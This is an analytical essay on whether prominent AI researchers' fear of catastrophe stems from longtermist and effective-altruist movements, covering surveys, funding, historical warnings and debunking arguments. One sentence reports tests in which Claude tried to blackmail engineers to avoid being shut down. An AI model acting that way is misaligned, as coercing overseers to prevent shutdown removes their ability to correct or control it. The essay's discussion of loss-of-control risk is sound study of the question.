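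Field suggests that scepticism may come from not knowing the safety literature. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Something else could also explain both, such as joining the kind of community that Ahmed and colleagues describe. In an experiment, Field gave each respondent a short passage to read, either a warning (one was by Russell) or an ordinary news article about AI. The warnings made little difference. With only 87 people left by that stage and four passages to compare, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but it provided no evidence that reading a few pages of argument changes anyone's mind.

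Field's response rate was about 10%, and most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the work, so the percentages may not hold for AI researchers as a whole. Most of the safety researchers wanted people to build AGI "eventually, but not soon". We'd expect that answer equally from people who hope for a posthuman utopia and people who hope for a cure for Alzheimer's, so we can't infer longtermism from it.

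### Newer surveys, and the missing question

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, but had not released the results when it wrote its FAQ. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites Field, Douglas and Krueger's survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automating AI research as a serious or primary risk. Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% of respondents preferred a slower pace. The two surveys asked different questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, though opinion may have shifted.

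For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for both their forecasts and their reasoning. The experts predicted that a deadly AI catastrophe would be about five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because society has less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one. Their reasoning was about how likely a catastrophe is, not why it would be bad. The threshold was the death of 10% of the world's population, or about 820 million people. Anyone would consider that a catastrophe, though more than seven billion people would survive.

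Late in 2025, researchers including Peter Slattery of MIT ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds. According to the University of Queensland (2026), the experts were concerned about misinformation, overreliance on AI and fraud even if no catastrophe happens. MIT Sloan reports that they expected AI's users and the general public to suffer most of the harm while having little power to prevent it. Of the surveys covered here, this one has the most evidence about whose losses are at stake. But a longtermist could also expect the public to suffer first, so the finding doesn't establish whose loss the experts think would make the danger terrible.

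No published question or result from these surveys, including those with safety researchers among their respondents, shows that anyone asked researchers why extinction would be bad or whether they accept longtermism. The two MIT students who interviewed signatories of the pause letter didn't ask either. UCL's open question let respondents mention future generations, but none of the team's categories is about those generations. One respondent, whose answer the team filed under creativity, did worry that "Coming generations will lack creativity", which sounds more like a continuation reason than a concern for the sum of future welfare.

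Survey designers could easily put Parfit's comparison of the two wars to AI researchers, then ask those who worry about extinction whether they would be just as worried if they gave no weight to the welfare of people born after today's grandchildren. The two questions would add perhaps a minute to an existing questionnaire.

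## Whether stated reasons refute the critics' genealogy

Bengio, Hinton and Russell explain their fear of AI catastrophe without relying on the far future. This doesn't show that Gebru and Torres are wrong about where the fear came from, because someone can learn about a danger from longtermists and fear it for their own reasons. Bengio and Russell also have well-documented links to longtermists and effective altruists, which are the best evidence for the critics' account.

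### Links through people and texts

Bengio heard about the danger for years from his student David Krueger. Mila's online profile *David Scott Krueger* links him to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Krueger told Canadian MPs that he has talked about extinction for over a decade, "every chance I get". He was already worried when he came to Montreal to study at Mila, so he didn't get the worry from Bengio. But he said that Hinton's online lectures had made him expect superintelligence within a few decades. So part of what Bengio heard from Krueger came from Hinton, who wasn't yet worried himself.

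People of Color in Tech reported that Gebru accused Bengio of joining the bundle, and that her evidence included his citing Bostrom. The version of *How Rogue AIs may Arise* now on Bengio's website, which differs slightly from the one he posted in May 2023, cites Bostrom once, near the end. Bengio writes that some people see rogue AI as a reason to consider a global dictatorship that watches every citizen second by second, and he cites a 2019 paper by Bostrom. He rejects the idea, arguing that such a government would probably concentrate on staying in power at the expense of both human rights and preventing AI catastrophes. He would rather reduce the number of people who might want to build a rogue AI, by providing food, health care and education for everyone and greatly reducing inequality.

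Gebru could have found stronger evidence in the same list of references. Bengio thinks the safest AI would have no goals of its own and would only try to understand the world, an idea that is now the basis of his research at LawZero. He notes that an earlier paper on AI "oracles" had discussed it. That paper's lead author, Stuart Armstrong, worked at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, though Bengio may have reached the idea independently.

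Russell's links are more formal. *Advisory Board additions*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), announced that he was joining the board with the philosopher Peter Singer, "a leading figure in Effective Altruism". He was already a member when GiveWell interviewed him in February 2014. GiveWell's notes list Bostrom as one of four other people worth talking to, and mention his "paperclip argument", about a machine that turns everything into paperclips because its only goal is to make them. Russell clearly knew these people and their arguments. But CSER wanted him to advise its researchers, so some of the influence went from him to them.

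There is much less to report about Hinton. Bengio thanks him for comments on the rogue AI post, and Hinton says others saw the danger long before he did, but neither fact connects him to a particular movement.

### Who paid, and when

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, has given Russell's research centre at Berkeley at least $17.5 million. The grant-maker, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

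| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Russell's centre | $5.6 million over five years |
| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | Russell's centre | $12.0 million over five years |
| By June 2025 | Donors including the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation | LawZero | About US$30 million in total |
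| August 2025 | Gates Foundation | LawZero | Undisclosed |
| September 2026 | Canada and Germany | LawZero | Up to C$300 million |

Open Philanthropy's first grant came three years after Russell had become worried about AI risks, so it was funding someone who already agreed with it. Its *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) says he seemed more focused on these risks than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. At the time he also had about $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust, $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $280,000 from DARPA, the American military research agency. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a larger renewal to expand the centre's research and student training.

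Bengio's case is a little different, because the money came first. Open Philanthropy gave his institute $2.4 million in 2017 for research on the risks of advanced AI, and he became alarmed six years later. The long gap makes it seem less likely that the grant changed his mind.

Most of LawZero's initial money came from people who already worried about AI. LawZero (2025) named five donors at its launch. One of them, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also co-founded CSER and invested early in Anthropic. Two months after the launch, LawZero announced a Gates Foundation grant to help it develop safety benchmarks and algorithms. The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* reports that LawZero's total funding had grown from US$30 million to more than US$35 million, so the grant was probably no more than a few million dollars. The Gates Foundation isn't entirely separate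 from the other funders, since Coefficient Giving quotes Bill Gates calling Open Philanthropy "a fantastic partner on high-impact giving".

Canada and Germany are much further from effective altruism than LawZero's earlier donors, and they have promised several times as much as those donors combined. Soltys's (2026) headline, *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, gives the full amount, though LawZero (2026) says "up to". Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the investment would help ensure that AI is built "on Canadian terms". The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) similarly mentions LawZero in an announcement about depending less on other countries' technology. Neither reason concerns the far future. LawZero says it became a non-profit partly to protect itself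 from government pressure, so anyone worried about its funders' influence should now worry at least as much about the two governments as about effective altruists.

Money is an even less likely explanation for Hinton's views. He sold his company to Google for $44 million and gave up his job there a decade later, before he spoke out.

### Warnings that came before longtermism

Computer scientists and mathematicians were discussing the danger long before any of these organisations existed. Turing, who helped found computer science, raised it in two lectures in 1951. In one, for BBC radio, he suggested that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Even then, he said, we should "as a species, feel greatly humbled". He thought the danger was remote but "certainly something which can give us anxiety".

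Norbert Wiener came closer to Russell's argument in his 1960 essay. He pointed out that a machine may act too fast for anyone to intervene, so people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Russell makes the same point with his King Midas problem and credits Wiener with it.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Turing, added the idea of an "intelligence explosion" in a 1965 paper. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) explains that an AI that can improve its own intelligence becomes better at improving itself, so its abilities might grow extremely fast. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. He began his paper by saying that humanity's survival depended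 on building one soon. Good therefore combined the hope and the fear that Gebru and Torres call "two sides of the same coin" 23 years before the Extropians launched their magazine.

| Year | Warnings about machines | The movements in the critics' genealogy |
|---|---|---|
| 1872 | Butler publishes *Erewhon* | |
| 1883 | | Galton coins "eugenics" |
| 1951 | Turing expects machines to take control | |
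| 1957 | | Huxley popularises "transhumanism" |
| 1960 | Wiener warns about giving machines the wrong purpose | |
| 1965 | Good describes the intelligence explosion | Singularitarians later adopt Good's idea |
| 1988 | | The Extropians launch their magazine, *Extropy* |
| 1995 | Russell and Norvig ask "What if we do succeed?" | |
| 2000 | | Yudkowsky founds the Singularity Institute |
| 2002 | | Bostrom defines existential risk |
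| About 2017 | | MacAskill and Ord coin "longtermism" |

Yudkowsky and other singularitarians built on I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, and Russell cites Good too. This is a problem for the critics, because one of the most frightening ideas in the TESCREAL bundle came from a codebreaker who had worked with Turing. Someone who learned it from Yudkowsky would have got it from within the bundle without taking anything from Galton. Gebru and Torres could reply that eugenics shaped the idea in another way, by teaching people to think of intelligence as a single quantity that ranks everyone. But Russell's argument doesn't need such a ranking, only a machine that is better than people at achieving its objectives.

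Russell was also asking his question as early as 1995, when the first edition of his textbook with Peter Norvig included a section near the end called "What if we do succeed?" On his Future of Life Institute page, he still gives almost the same question as his reason for caring about the subject. In the late 1990s he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture". According to GiveWell, it left him thinking that most people in the field weren't interested in AI's long-term effects.

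But Russell didn't answer the question in 1995. He recalls in *Human Compatible* that the section mentioned good and bad outcomes without reaching a firm conclusion. By 2010, he writes, the people who thought superhuman AI might be bad were mostly outsiders to mainstream AI research. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were prominent among them. Russell seems to have come to the question on his own and borrowed parts of the answer.

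The date of the word "longtermism" proves very little. Russell couldn't have called himself a longtermist in 1995 or 2013, but the main ideas are older than the name. Parfit compared the two wars in 1984, and in 2003 Bostrom argued that delaying the settlement of space would mean the loss of an astronomical number of potential lives.

### From stated reasons to a refutation

To refute the critics with what the three researchers say, we would need four premises:

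1. The critics claim that a TESCREAL ideology motivates researchers who fear AI catastrophe.
2. If it did, the researchers would give far-future reasons.
3. Bengio, Hinton and Russell don't give far-future reasons.
4. They are right about their own reasons.

The first premise fits only some of the critics' claims. It fits Gebru's remark that Bengio had fully aligned himself with the bundle, but not her argument in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022) that effective altruism is "driving the research agenda" in AI. Effective altruists could do that by paying for research, whatever the researchers believed, so Bengio's love for his grandson is not evidence against that argument.

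The second premise is true of strong longtermists, at least when they are talking to people who agree with them. It is less clearly true of people who hold the other views in the bundle. Transhumanists who hope to live for a thousand years have a strong reason to fear AI even if they care only about people alive today, because they have more to lose than anyone. But we would expect them to talk about life extension, and the closest any of the three comes is Russell's remark in 2013 that superintelligence might help people to live forever.

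The third premise mostly holds. The main exceptions are Bengio's remark about a risk of 10<sup>-20</sup> and Russell's discussion of population ethics, and neither is central to its author's argument. The remaining question is whether to believe what people say about their own reasons.

### How far to trust what people say about themselves

The journalist Claire Brownell asked Bengio whether TESCREAL thinking had affected his views. According to Brownell (2023), in *Doom, Inc*, he replied by email that he does not identify as an effective altruist and isn't affiliated with the Future of Life Institute or the Center for AI Safety. He didn't directly answer her question.

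This was a convenient time to distance oneself from effective altruism. Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange had collapsed a year earlier, and in the week before Brownell's article appeared, OpenAI's board had fired and rehired Sam Altman. An OpenAI investor and several chief executives were blaming or criticising effective altruism, so even a committed effective altruist might have hesitated to identify as one. Someone can also reject that label and still be a longtermist, so Bengio's reply doesn't settle whether he is one.

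A researcher who says he fears for his grandchildren will face almost no criticism and doesn't have to explain any philosophy. It therefore matters what researchers said to people who would have welcomed far-future reasons. Bengio didn't give such reasons to 80,000 Hours, and GiveWell's notes from 2014 don't record Russell giving them. Russell even had something to gain from doing so, since one of his interviewers, Alexander Berger, later became head of Open Philanthropy.

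People can also be wrong about their own reasons without lying. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

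Bengio thinks something similar happened to him. He told Goldman that psychologists call it "motivated cognition", and that people don't allow themselves thoughts that "threaten who we think we are". This makes him seem honest. But if he went years without knowing why he wasn't worried, he might not know exactly why he is worried now, so we should be a little less confident in his account.

We can rely more on what the researchers would give up than on the reasons they state. Bengio would accept refusing indefinitely to run experiments that risk creating uncontrolled AGI. A grandfather would lose very little by that, but someone who longs for a posthuman utopia could lose nearly everything. So Bengio probably doesn't care much about reaching such a utopia.

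This test is harder to apply to Hinton because he doesn't think people will stop developing AI. His preference for humans over conscious machines is better evidence, because he called it selfish, and someone trying to look good would be unlikely to say that.

### When the origin of a belief counts against it

Even if the critics were right about every link, it would be a mistake to conclude from this alone that AI is safe. Philosophers call this the genetic fallacy, which means judging whether a belief is true only by where it came from.

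How someone came to hold a belief sometimes affects whether they have reason to hold it. Suppose Marta believes her neighbour stole her bicycle because her brother told her so, and she discovers that he invented the story to sell her a lock. The neighbour may still have stolen it, but Marta no longer has any reason to think so. If she also has a video of the neighbour wheeling the bicycle away, she still has good reason to believe it despite her brother's lie.

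Philosophers call this kind of challenge a debunking argument. It has to show that the believer would hold the belief whether or not it was true, and that she has no independent grounds for it. If it shows both, she should no longer be confident in the belief, though it might still be true.

Applied to AI, the argument would be that people in the TESCREAL movements expect either heaven or hell, so they would have predicted a catastrophe however machines turned out. That may be a fair criticism of someone who became certain of doom in 1999. It is a much weaker criticism of Bengio, who knew the prediction for years but was unmoved until he saw ChatGPT. The researchers also have other evidence, such as the tests Goldman mentions in which Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. The tests were artificial, and how much they show is debatable, but their results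 didn't depend on anyone's views about posthumans.

The critics' challenge is more serious for the probability estimates. Hinton's 10% to 20% is a guess between LeCun's optimism and the confident pessimism of Yudkowsky, who is central to the critics' account. If Yudkowsky is confident for bad reasons, Hinton has given weight to a view he shouldn't trust and should probably lower his estimate. He needn't lower it very far, because surveyed researchers who had barely thought about superhuman AI gave a median of 5%, though many of them may have been guessing too.

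We can also try to explain away the views of people who aren't worried. Bengio says he ignored the danger because he wanted to feel good about his work, and the head of an AI company has a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to think his products are safe. If suspicious origins were enough to dismiss a belief, we would have to dismiss much of the confidence that AI is safe as well as the fear that it isn't.

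The values at stake are even harder to debunk. If a eugenicist was the first to describe some danger to children, parents still had their own reasons for not wanting their children to die.

### Sincere people and inherited ideas

As Jaiswal notes, Gebru and Torres concede that not everyone who wants to build AGI shares the TESCREAL worldview. They can say the same about people who fear AGI, which is a better reply to Bengio than accusing him of secretly being a longtermist. A sincere person can pick up an idea and pass it on without knowing its history or noticing what it assumes and who benefits from it.

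Well-meaning people sometimes do harm by relying on an idea whose origins they haven't examined. For years, American laboratories used a formula that raised Black patients' estimated kidney function by about 16%. This made their kidneys look healthier than the same blood test result would have suggested in anyone else, which could delay a place on the transplant list. Most doctors who relied on the formula weren't racists, and many probably never thought about where the adjustment came from. Their good intentions didn't help the patients, and a doctor who answered complaints about the formula by saying how much she cared about her patients would not have addressed the complaints.

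Doctors changed the formula in 2021 because people had identified a particular number in it and explained why it was harmful. Pointing out that race science has an ugly history would not have been enough. This suggests that Gebru and Torres still need to identify a similar assumption in the argument that people could lose control of AI.

Hinton thinks people will keep developing AI because it is so useful, but Bengio and Russell both want governments to be able to stop or delay it, so the three don't share an assumption that the technology is inevitable. Nor do they assume that future lives should outweigh present ones. Their argument does depend on the assumption that a machine can have goals and pursue them competently across many tasks, so the critics are on stronger ground there. But that assumption is about machines, and we can test it by seeing what AI agents do.

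Richard Sutton, who pioneered reinforcement learning, took this more direct approach. He told Brownell that he had turned down Bengio's request to sign the pause letter. He said he had read Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, looking for an argument, but had found only scenarios that seemed implausible to him. He suspected a campaign to frighten the public, but he didn't need that suspicion to reject the scenarios. If Sutton is right that they are implausible, Bengio should stop worrying whether or not the TESCREAL movements influenced him.

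### A separate answer to each claim

The critics are partly right about origins. Krueger, Bostrom and the people around them helped draw Bengio's attention to the danger and gave Russell some of his arguments. The evidence that they influenced Hinton is much weaker. But Bengio, Russell and Hinton could also have found the basic idea in Turing, Wiener or Good, and Russell was already asking the question in 1995. The critics' attempt to trace the fear further back, to eugenics, has the least support. Some people in the movements had eugenic beliefs, but that doesn't show that the fear of losing control came from those beliefs.

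The critics' claim about motives fits these three researchers poorly. Their stated reasons are some evidence against it, and Bengio's willingness to do without superintelligence is better evidence. But this evidence has little bearing on the founders of AI companies, who may well want to colonise the galaxy.

Money seems to have amplified the worry more than it caused it. Without new funding, Russell would not have planned to announce his centre, which was partly meant to bring more researchers into the field. Open Philanthropy also paid a publicity firm $17,000 to promote *Human Compatible*. Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, told Brownell that the abundance of effective altruist money had probably influenced younger academics "somewhat". He gave no figures, but he is probably at least partly right, because junior researchers need grants far more than Hinton does.

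Organisers also used the famous researchers' names to recruit others. In May 2023 Tegmark sent an email asking people to sign the extinction statement, with the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". One recipient was Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico who had signed the pause letter because he was worried about jobs and personal data. He thought the idea of AI wiping out humanity had little basis in science, and he did not sign. He hadn't known that Open Philanthropy had funded both the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety. The institute told Brownell that it had received nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020 and wasn't affiliated with effective altruism.

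The hardest of the four questions is whose interests the worry serves. The critics can point out that some of the same people funded both the warnings and the companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Tallinn invested in Anthropic. This supports Gebru's complaint that effective altruists helped create a race to build harmful systems, but it doesn't show that Bengio's warnings helped the companies.

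Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence that talk of extinction increases investment in AI, and found none. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have made both investors keener and researchers more worried. One of the group works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the explanation is plausible. The effect of extinction warnings on investment probably depends on whether they lead governments to pass laws that cost AI companies money.
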